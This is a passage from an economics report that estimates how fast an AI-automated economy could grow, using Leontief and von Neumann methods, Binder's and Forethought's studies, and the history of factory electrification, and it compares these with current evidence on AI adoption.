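Construction delays slow growth, because an unfinished factory produces nothing. If all equipment takes T years to enter service, the growth rate has to satisfy:

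1−a = k·(g+d)·e^(gT)

The last factor appears because the equipment entering service now was started T years ago, and a growing economy has to start more today than it did then.

| Delay before equipment starts producing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| 6 months | 15 months |
| 2 years | 24 months |
| 4 years | 35 months |

If everything took as long as a new chip plant, this economy would need about three years to double.

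### Leontief's tables and von Neumann's growth rate

In a real economy, steelmakers need machines and machine makers need steel. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables in the 1930s to track such links. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. The calculation looks for a growth rate g and a mix of industries x that satisfy:

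x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

The list x gives the output of each industry. A·x is the output that all industries use up as materials, D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and g·K·x is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. With one good, the equation becomes 1 = a + d·k + g·k, which is the earlier formula rearranged. With many goods, the solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain the fastest growth. The mix matters because an economy that doubled its machine factories but not its steel mills would soon run short of steel.

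In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applied this method to US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and defines it as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. In his scenario, robots and computers replace every worker, but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He finds that output could double roughly every year.

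His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the details, using the 398 industries for which the tables are complete enough. The table below converts its growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
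| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

The delays in the fourth row average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. They are shorter than the construction times because a builder commits materials gradually. In a factory that takes a year to build, the average part is committed about six months before completion.

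Binder also says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, close to the 22 months in the one-good example. Binder's figure probably leaves out construction delays. The table's last row, in which people give up about half of the possible growth, shows slower growth for plants that run day and night.

An economy of self-reproducing machines could grow faster than today's mainly because it would reinvest more of its output. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense today because there would be nobody to work in them.

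In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, while most consumer services would disappear. The rapid growth isn't specific to the United States. With free labour and less detailed tables, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives doubling times from about a year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany.

Robots make up little of the cost. A $30,000 humanoid that worked every hour of the year at the pace of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. No robot can do that today, so Binder also tests robot and computing costs ten times as high. He calls the effect insignificant, but in his series the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants run as they are today. The computing cost is especially uncertain because it depends on the computing power of the human brain, and plausible estimates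 of that span a factor of 10,000.

### The first few years

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth. It has plenty of restaurants and houses but few factories that make machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore simulates the transition across 71 industries, while keeping consumption at or above its present level.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and the economy can redirect resources to them. Utilities, mostly electricity, grow most slowly because they are already large and need a lot of equipment per unit of output. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy. The table shows how many years utilities take to double if plants run day and night.

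| Largest share of output invested | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

In the middle case of the top row, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years. By then the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, because much of the existing stock is housing or still in use.

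A half-year delay is optimistic for electricity because the typical US power project takes almost five years. Much of that time is spent on studies and permits. AI might shorten this work, but governments would also have to change the requirements. Unless they did, the first doubling would take longer than four years.

The robots would arrive sooner than the power. The simulated robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year, roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimates for factories run by people.

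A simpler calculation in the same part describes investors who build a separate automated economy and let it grow by itself. Its output matches that of the existing economy after about five years if they invest 13 percent of GDP every year, and after about 12 years if they invest 0.1 percent. The amount invested matters little because most of the final size comes from the machines' own growth. A country might therefore start such growth without the support of most of its companies, provided the machines needed no outside help.

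### Forethought's three stages

Binder's calculation begins when machines can do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, also consider what happens before that. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who produce much more than they do now.
2. Robots replace the workers, and factories run entirely by AI produce more robots and factories.
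3. Very small machines build things at the molecular scale, and can multiply much faster because small objects take less time to make.

The first stage is the most relevant to software-first automation, because it requires no new robots. Workers could wear cameras and microphones while an AI watched their work and advised them. The AI could also redesign a factory's schedule or coordinate thousands of people on one project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

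| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move into manual jobs |

The three increases multiply to 12, rounded down to 10. The second, a threefold increase, is the least convincing because top firms often have better equipment, locations or products, which an AI manager couldn't copy quickly. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that a 90th-percentile plant produces roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant in its industry, and assumes AI could close only about a third of such gaps. Replacing the threefold increase with the resulting 17 percent gain cuts the total to less than fivefold.

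Multiplying the increases may also count some gains twice, since well-run firms are productive partly because they have productive staff. Twice as many manual workers would need twice as much equipment, unless plants ran extra shifts. A twofold to fivefold gain seems more plausible than a tenfold one, and even that assumes people would accept constant monitoring and instruction.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories could produce their own value in new equipment in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

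The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost. A simple calculation gives about five months. Adjusting for the limits of that calculation raises the estimate to one to two years, and removing the cost of human office work from robot production lowers it to about a year. The paper gives this method less weight.

The two methods and Binder's tables roughly agree, but they aren't fully independent, because they all compare the value of today's output with the cost of today's equipment and assume that AI has removed the need for workers. Davidson and Hadshar are also inconsistent about the initial doubling time, which they put at around a year in the main text but at probably "a few years" in the appendix.

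They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Evidence from other industries suggests that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each. The number of robots would then be 8 times as high after three years and 512 times as high after five and a quarter. With a constant doubling time of one year, it would be only 38 times as high by then.

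For the third stage, they use animals as a guide to the fastest possible doubling. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but flies eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an economy of machines would have to mine copper and build chip plants.

### Work that still needs people

Binder argues that production could keep growing for years even if some tasks resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, everyone could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

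The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that everyone could move is optimistic. If only half of the displaced workers took up the remaining tasks, production could grow about tenfold. The result also depends on the fraction of one in 20. If people still had to do all of heavy industry's manual work, the limit would be the tripling estimated earlier.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, counts growth as explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent in a year. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues instead require the growth rate to keep rising. A 20-fold increase in output over ten years averages 35 percent a year, which would qualify under the review's definition, while a tripling over the same period averages less than 12 percent. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that growth could surge for a while even if people still did some tasks,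 particularly if the other tasks were automated within about ten years.

Growth also depends on which tasks resist automation. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is essential, or a "bottleneck", if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work also grows without limit or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Work is "supplementary" if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price doesn't rise without limit. Restrepo suggests that essential work includes energy, logistics and maintaining infrastructure, while supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

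If AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, Restrepo shows that the economy eventually automates all essential work. Output then approaches:

Y = A·(Q + H) + N

Q is the economy's computing power, and H is the computing power needed to replace the people who still compete with AI. N is the contribution of people whose supplementary work AI hasn't taken over, and A is a constant. While the number of people stays the same, H is fixed and N can't exceed a fixed limit. If H is 100 and Q rises from 100 to 10,000, their sum rises from 200 to 10,100, so nearly all further growth comes from Q.

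In Restrepo's model, output ultimately grows as fast as computing power. He takes the growth of computing power as given, so his result doesn't include a doubling time. Binder tries to supply one by estimating how fast an economy could make more chips, along with the machines and power plants they need.

Restrepo's distinction explains why shortages of babysitters or live musicians wouldn't stop machines from making more machines. A shortage of maintenance workers, by contrast, would stop growth once existing machines broke down faster than people could repair them. The distinction doesn't settle which jobs are supplementary, which Restrepo says will depend partly on people's preferences.

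Binder also measures physical output, such as steel and electricity, and avoids converting it into GDP. If steel production grew 20-fold while the number of nurses stayed the same, nursing would take up a growing share of spending, so GDP could rise much less than 20-fold. His result and the Jones–Tonetti formula can therefore both be correct, because weak links in services may limit the value of output without limiting how many machines the economy can build.

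### Chips, metals and energy

Chips may be the most serious physical constraint. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that expanding advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long construction times by building more plants early. But he had not studied the question in detail, and acknowledged that his calculation might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector.

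The calculation probably understates how much equipment chipmakers need. The tables list what 398 industries buy, but the figures for how much equipment they own cover only about 70 broader groups. The calculation therefore uses the group average for chipmakers' equipment per dollar of output, even though their plants are among the most expensive in the world. Fast growth would still be possible, but the first few doublings could take longer than the calculation implies.

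Most metals are a smaller problem. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. If the economy grew tenfold, miners might have to use ore with 0.15 percent copper, and would need about three times as much equipment for each tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

Oil would run short sooner, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would largely exhaust the reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that switching to electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 17 or 18, not counting construction delays. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder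 agrees is too little. With realistic storage and delays, a doubling time of two years is a better guess for an economy that doesn't burn fossil fuels.

### Better production methods

Binder's estimate that the economy would double in a year assumes the production methods of 2017, which suited an economy with expensive workers and cheap loans. An automated economy would use different methods and wouldn't need things like offices or payroll systems. Removing these shortens the estimated doubling time to about nine months, even with construction delays. Binder is more confident in this adjustment than in his others.

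Older production methods can allow even faster growth. The maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because firms have replaced workers with expensive machines. A 1947 steel mill might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it has less equipment for each tonne of steel. If cheap robots do the workers' jobs, the older kind of mill can reproduce itself sooner. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines several changes of this kind and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

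An engineer who commented on that estimate had made a cruder calculation that a machine shop with human staff could reproduce its equipment in about a year. Assuming smaller machines and work around the clock, he reduced this to about five weeks. His first figure gives some independent support for yearly doubling, although a machine shop doesn't have to produce its own steel or electricity.

Energy limits how far such improvements can go. A solar panel has to produce as much energy as it took to build before it has supplied enough to build another. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the energy payback time for solar power with today's technology at 1.6 years, counting everything the panels require. At that rate, solar power can't double faster than about every 13 months, however cheap robots become.

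The same part sketches a solar power system that lasts one year instead of 25 and therefore needs far less material. The system, including storage, 1,000 kilometres of power lines and the factories that make it all, could double in about two weeks. It relies on a type of solar cell that companies don't yet produce at scale, and the system's materials would begin to run short after a few doublings of the world's power supply. The two-week limit applies only to energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder doesn't estimate how fast they could double with advanced technology.

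### Demand and political refusal

Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. There would be uses for the first few doublings, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But poor people would need some way to pay for those goods, and many would have lost their wages.

After that, growth would depend on what the machines' owners wanted. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could grow at 80 percent a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years and could use the difference to build weapons. This gives rival states a strong reason to keep investing, but only a weak one to companies that expect their customers to have enough.

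Governments might also refuse to allow such growth. Binder thinks a refusal would be hard to sustain, because any country that permitted automated factories would become far richer than its neighbours within a few years. This argument is more convincing once many countries can build the machines. Early on, a few countries would control most advanced chip production, and they could delay everyone else by restricting exports. Local opposition to mines and power lines could also slow growth considerably, even if no government decided to stop it.

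### What automated coding leaves out

These calculations apply only if machines can make every essential input, including the work that people now do. A model that writes perfect software would supply only one of those inputs. The supply of miners, electricians and machine operators would still limit output, and the gain from free software would be the one-time increase of a few percent estimated earlier.

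AI that could do all remote work would come much closer. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. This is plausible, but it makes doing all remote work a very high standard. Today's agents fall well short of it in both office work and robot control. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI was not close to AGI, and that he had tried and failed to automate his own job.

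The calculations are therefore little help in predicting whether or when yearly doubling will begin. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made the same point. *Explosive growth from AI automation* also cautions against high confidence, because such predictions extend economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

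Automated coding could still make the premise true sooner by speeding up research on AI and robot control. Even then, yearly doubling would not start immediately, because companies would first have to build the robots, chip plants and power stations. In Binder's simulation, the electricity supply takes about four years to double after AI can do all the work.

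## Why adoption takes years: electric power and AI in firms today

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Motors provided less than 5 percent of the power for factory machines in 1899 and about 78 percent in 1929, and most of the gain in productivity came after 1919. The economic historian Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Electrification is now a standard example for people who expect AI to change the economy slowly, however capable the models become.

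### From one shaft to a motor on each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the switch to electric power, based on engineers' accounts. Before electricity, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When a shaft broke, a whole room could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, so workers often carried materials back and forth across the floor.

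Manufacturers replaced this system in three steps:

1. **Electric line shaft drive.** A motor took the place of the steam engine and turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. **Group drive.** Several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 of them by 1892.
3. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but it became the most common system only after the First World War.

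Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the factory saved less than 1 percent of its total costs. The bakery that got its software for free also saved little, because software was a small part of its costs.

Unit drive brought larger gains because it let manufacturers place machines in the order the work passed through them. Without shafts overhead, they could install cranes, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same space, machinery and workers. He was summarising what manufacturers told engineering societies, and manufacturers with disappointing results may have been less eager to speak.

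### What held factories back

Unit drive was expensive to install. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Toolmakers were also slow to redesign their machines. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive.

Electricity was also slow to become cheap. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by about 7 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. Some utilities also helped customers with the engineering. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and install them at no charge.

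David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put more weight on how well the old factories still worked. Replacing a working steam plant was often unprofitable, so many firms added motors and kept their shafts. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built new single-storey factories around unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

Records from North Carolina fit this account. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found that steam-powered factories switched to electricity more readily than water-powered ones, probably because owners had already sunk money into water power. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify. Corporations were also more likely to do so, mainly because they had more capital.

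### The surge of the 1920s

The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing.

| Decade | Electric share of factory power at the end | Change in output per hour | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | Under 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1899–1909 | Just under 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Electric motors spread for thirty years while productivity growth stayed about the same. Then output per hour grew five or six times as fast as before. The last column is the best evidence that better factory layouts contributed, because firms that merely bought more machines would have got less output from each dollar of equipment, as they had in earlier decades.

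Part of the delay would have occurred even if no factory had needed a new layout. If electrification cuts every factory's costs by the same percentage, industry productivity grows fastest when the most factories are switching. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, that happens about halfway through. David calculates that the peak in productivity growth comes after the 50 percent mark, which American factories passed shortly before 1920.

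Damron's study of North Carolina cotton mills gives the clearest view of how electrification affected individual factories. The share of mills that used electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Damron followed individual mills and found that output per worker rose by about 10 percent in those that electrified, compared with those that didn't. Extra machinery and power explained little of the gain, and the electrified mills didn't run more night shifts or make better products, so reorganisation is the most likely cause.

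Mills that relied entirely on electricity were also much further ahead than those that kept some steam or water power. This comparison is weaker evidence because it doesn't follow the same mills over time, and the best-run mills may have been the ones that switched completely.

### Objections to David's account

Output per hour in manufacturing rose by 72 percent in the 1920s, far more than a gain of 10 percent per mill can explain. The electric share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in that decade, so if the factories that switched had gained 10 percent each, output per hour would have risen by only about 2.5 percent. New factories probably gained more than old mills, and many plants that already had motors moved from group drive to unit drive. But much of the increase must have had other causes.

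Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimate that electrical equipment, including its spillovers, accounted for 28 percent of TFP growth in manufacturing during the 1920s. They conclude that the rest came from many unrelated improvements. David and Wright name another cause. The United States had closed its borders to mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to reorganise.

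A different objection is that reorganising may not take long. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, both near early hydropower plants and far from them. Near the plants, productivity in the power-intensive industries had already pulled ahead by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries were also using more capital and a different mix of workers. In a national comparison that ignored location, the long delay reappeared. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that electricity brought benefits quickly wherever it was cheap, but was not yet worth much to most early users.

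This is the most important objection for AI. If firms are slow because they need years to reorganise, better models will speed them up only a little, but if AI isn't yet good enough for their work, adoption could accelerate sharply once it is. Fiszbein and colleagues don't rule out some delay from reorganisation, because ten years is still a long time and part of the early gain may have come from cheap energy alone.

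The American experience wasn't universal, either. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, studied manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from electricity. But by the mid-1930s, the other four countries used only about as much electricity per worker as the United States had in 1920. On David's account, their productivity surge would have been due in the following decade, which the Second World War disrupted.

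David warned in 2000 that the path of computers would depend on private and public decisions not yet made, and he never claimed that one technology's timetable predicts another's.

### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries. The average lag between invention and adoption was 45 years, and it was roughly four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated average lags of about 50 years for electricity and about 15 for personal computers and mobile phones.

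This trend can't continue, because it would soon give negative lags. The lags also run only until a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before the technology changes output. By that standard, AI's lag is close to zero, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies but falling behind in how much they use them. Firms may differ in the same way, because a firm can buy access to a model in minutes but can take years to put it to much use.

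### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make a firm look less productive at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Accountants record the purchase of a machine as an investment, but when employees spend a year redesigning procedures, retraining colleagues and cleaning up data, their wages are mostly recorded as ordinary costs. The company has built something valuable, but the statistics don't count it as output.

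Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them rebuild the company's procedures around AI instead of producing units. They then return to their old work, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 15 percent.

| Year | Employees reorganising | Measured output | Output if the reorganisation counted as investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
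| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 115 | 115 |
| 4 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises to 15 percent above its starting level, which gives the curve its J shape. The company loses 20 units in the first two years and recovers them about a third of the way through the fourth year.

From year 3, the statistics overstate productivity instead of understating it. The new procedures cost 20 units to build. If they lose 15 percent of their value each year and the owners expect a 10 percent return, their yearly cost is 25 percent of 20, or 5 units, as it would be for a machine. So only 10 of the 15 extra units are a true productivity gain, but the statistics count all 15.

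Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated this hidden investment from stock prices. If investors value software-heavy companies at far more than their recorded assets, the software probably came with valuable procedures and skills. After correcting for hidden investment linked to computers and software, they estimated that US TFP in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level. Stock prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the correction may be too large.

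*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that US manufacturers that adopted AI between 2017 and 2021 tended to become less productive at first, and that older firms lost the most productivity. Early adopters later grew faster. The adopters mostly used older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict when a machine will fail, which may need more preparation than a language model.

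The J-curve is easy to misuse because projects that never pay off also start with a loss. A fall in productivity is a sign of future gains only if separate evidence shows that firms are building something useful. David also warned that some of the resources firms spend on a new technology go into approaches that fail.

### How far AI has spread

About a quarter of US businesses used AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers workers, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers profits. The last row of the table repeats the mid-2026 estimate by Korinek and colleagues from an earlier section.

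| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | About 25% |
| US computing and publishing businesses that use AI | Over 60% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |
| Work for which people use AI | 1.4% |

The Census Bureau counts a business as an AI user even if AI does very little there, and most American businesses are small. The figure for work measures how much of the job AI does, so it is the closest match to the electric share of factory power. That figure is 1.4 percent, which is about where electric motors were in the 1890s, although AI use could grow much faster.

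With so little use, AI should barely affect productivity statistics. If it cut the time for that 1.4 percent of work by a third, output per hour would rise by only about half a percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. A half-percent gain spread over several years would be hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations, so the 2.1 percent figure is little evidence of AI's potential, high or low.

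McKinsey's 37 percent is more disappointing, because it had not risen since the year before, although the models had improved a great deal. Companies may have added AI to old procedures, much as early manufacturers attached electric motors to old shafts. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days to settle but only two hours of work. If AI halves the work, it saves only an hour, because most of the ten days is spent waiting for someone to deal with the claim. To settle it in a day, the insurer would have to remove most of the handovers and let AI approve ordinary claims.

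### Manufacturing and construction

The information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, was ahead of the physical industries in using AI from the start. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that 18.1 percent of information businesses used AI in early 2024, compared with 1.4 percent in construction. Manufacturers were also below the national average. The Census Bureau has since broadened its question, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for late 2026.

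Most businesses that had no plans to use AI said it didn't apply to what they do. A roofing company could use it for quotes, invoices and scheduling, though not for the roofing itself. But those office tasks are a small part of the company's costs, so the owner loses little by waiting to adopt AI.

Construction has been slow to benefit from new technology. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) found that value added per worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Measurement error may explain some of that decline, but builders did not share in the gains that computers brought to other industries. Every site is different, many firms are tiny, and local rules vary.

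Large gaps in adoption between sectors are normal. Damron notes that in 1930, when motors already provided almost 80 percent of factory power, only 10 percent of American farms had electricity. Farms were far from power lines, and better motors could not change that. AI in construction is similarly held back by the lack of robots that can work on a building site.

### The argument over slow diffusion

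The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve in months, but products for serious work need long testing because a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results in practice. They cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

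Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations can only change so fast, citing the electrification of factories. They add that rapid growth in the number of AI users is misleading, because many people use it for only a small part of their work. Gallup's 2026 figures still fit that description, since more than three times as many employees use AI at least occasionally as use it daily.

People who expect faster adoption reply that AI won't remain a tool. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicts a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness*. A company would bring it in like a new employee, introducing it to colleagues, giving it access to company systems and assigning it work. This would take far less effort than fitting today's models into a business, so many companies might skip that step and adopt AI suddenly.

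The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that if companies aren't rushing to take on AI workers, the models must still lack important abilities. An AI worker should be easier to take on than a person, he reasons, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Slow adoption would then be a sign of weak technology, much as Fiszbein and colleagues believe it was with electricity.

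The evidence on ability supports Patel. None of the six models in Epoch AI's latest test met the standard for an employee, so companies have not yet been able to hire the worker Aschenbrenner describes. Today's adoption rate is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if they could.

Coding is the best available test of how quickly people adopt AI, because models are already good enough at it for everyday use. AI writes most new code at Anthropic and Google, and programmers elsewhere have also adopted it quickly. This is very fast by historical standards. But programmers choose many of their own tools and can test the results immediately, which few other workers can do.

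The comparison with hiring also makes adoption sound easier than it is. A company that hires a thousand people has to decide who may spend money, sign contracts or see medical records, and who checks their work. Even at Anthropic, which has strong reasons to move quickly, agents spend most of their time waiting for people. Giving agents more authority would remove much of that delay, but the company has to trust them first.

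New companies could avoid some of these problems by organising themselves around AI from the beginning, as new factories did with unit drive. A software firm or a small accounting practice can start within months and take customers from slower competitors. A new hospital or steel mill needs permits and takes years to build, so existing ones would face less pressure from new competitors to adopt AI quickly.

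### Delays that coding AI could shorten

Coding agents could do much of the software work that now slows adoption. Many companies rely on programs that nobody has fully documented, and an agent can read the code, connect it to newer systems and write tests. Agents can also help move records from an old system to a new one. If a hospital has recorded allergies in three formats, an agent can write a program that converts them and lists the entries it can't interpret. A nurse or doctor still has to settle those cases, because a wrong guess could harm a patient.

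Licences are harder to speed up. Law, medicine and aviation have rules about who may do the work or which equipment they may use, and faster programming doesn't change those rules. AI can prepare an application for approval in a day, but the trial still takes a year if the regulator requires a year of results.

Liability also makes companies cautious. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. A company that lets AI approve loans or design bridges risks far more. Insurers can help cover such losses once they know how often the AI fails, but learning that requires experience with real customers.

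Redesigning a plant takes time, even though coding AI can compare thousands of layouts in simulation. Workers still have to move the machines, and the owner may prefer to wait until the old equipment wears out.

To illustrate how much these differences matter, the table gives invented figures for the months an insurer and a manufacturer might need to reorganise around AI, assuming coding agents do the software work about six times as fast.

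| Step | Insurer today | Insurer with coding AI | Manufacturer today | Manufacturer with coding AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and data migration | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Contracts, approvals and legal review | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Trial alongside the old system | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training and new procedures | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Equipment and building work | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 24 | 14 | 36 | 31 |

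The insurer finishes 42 percent sooner and the manufacturer 14 percent sooner. Even if the software work took no time, the insurer would need a year and the manufacturer two and a half. Both could save more time by overlapping some steps. The insurer could train its staff during the trial, for example, but the manufacturer can't test a production line before someone has built it.

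## What happened when one sector moved ahead: machine tools, computers and industrial robots

Any factory that wanted an electric motor could buy one, so the history of motors is mainly about how long owners took to use them well. With software-first automation, it is less clear that progress in one sector gives other sectors anything they can use. American gunmakers, computer makers and carmakers each moved far ahead of other industries in one kind of production. The gunmakers' methods eventually changed much of metalworking, and computers became an input to every industry, but robots spread far less evenly.

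### From muskets to cars

In the early 19th century, gunsmiths filed each part of a musket until it fitted the others. American armories and a few private gunmakers then developed machine tools, powered machines that cut or shape metal, that were accurate enough to make interchangeable parts, which workers could assemble without filing.

Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, explained how such methods reached industries unrelated to guns. Revolvers and bicycles are very different products, but the makers of both have to drill, mill and grind metal to precise dimensions. Rosenberg called this similarity in production technological convergence. It allowed a firm that built machine tools to solve a problem for one industry and sell the solution to another.

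| Industry | What it took from earlier industries | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms, from the 1810s | – | Milling machines, forging with dies |
| Sewing machines, from the 1850s | Forging with dies, by 1856 | Better metal casting |
| Bicycles, from 1878 | A corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford | Precisely ground ball bearings |
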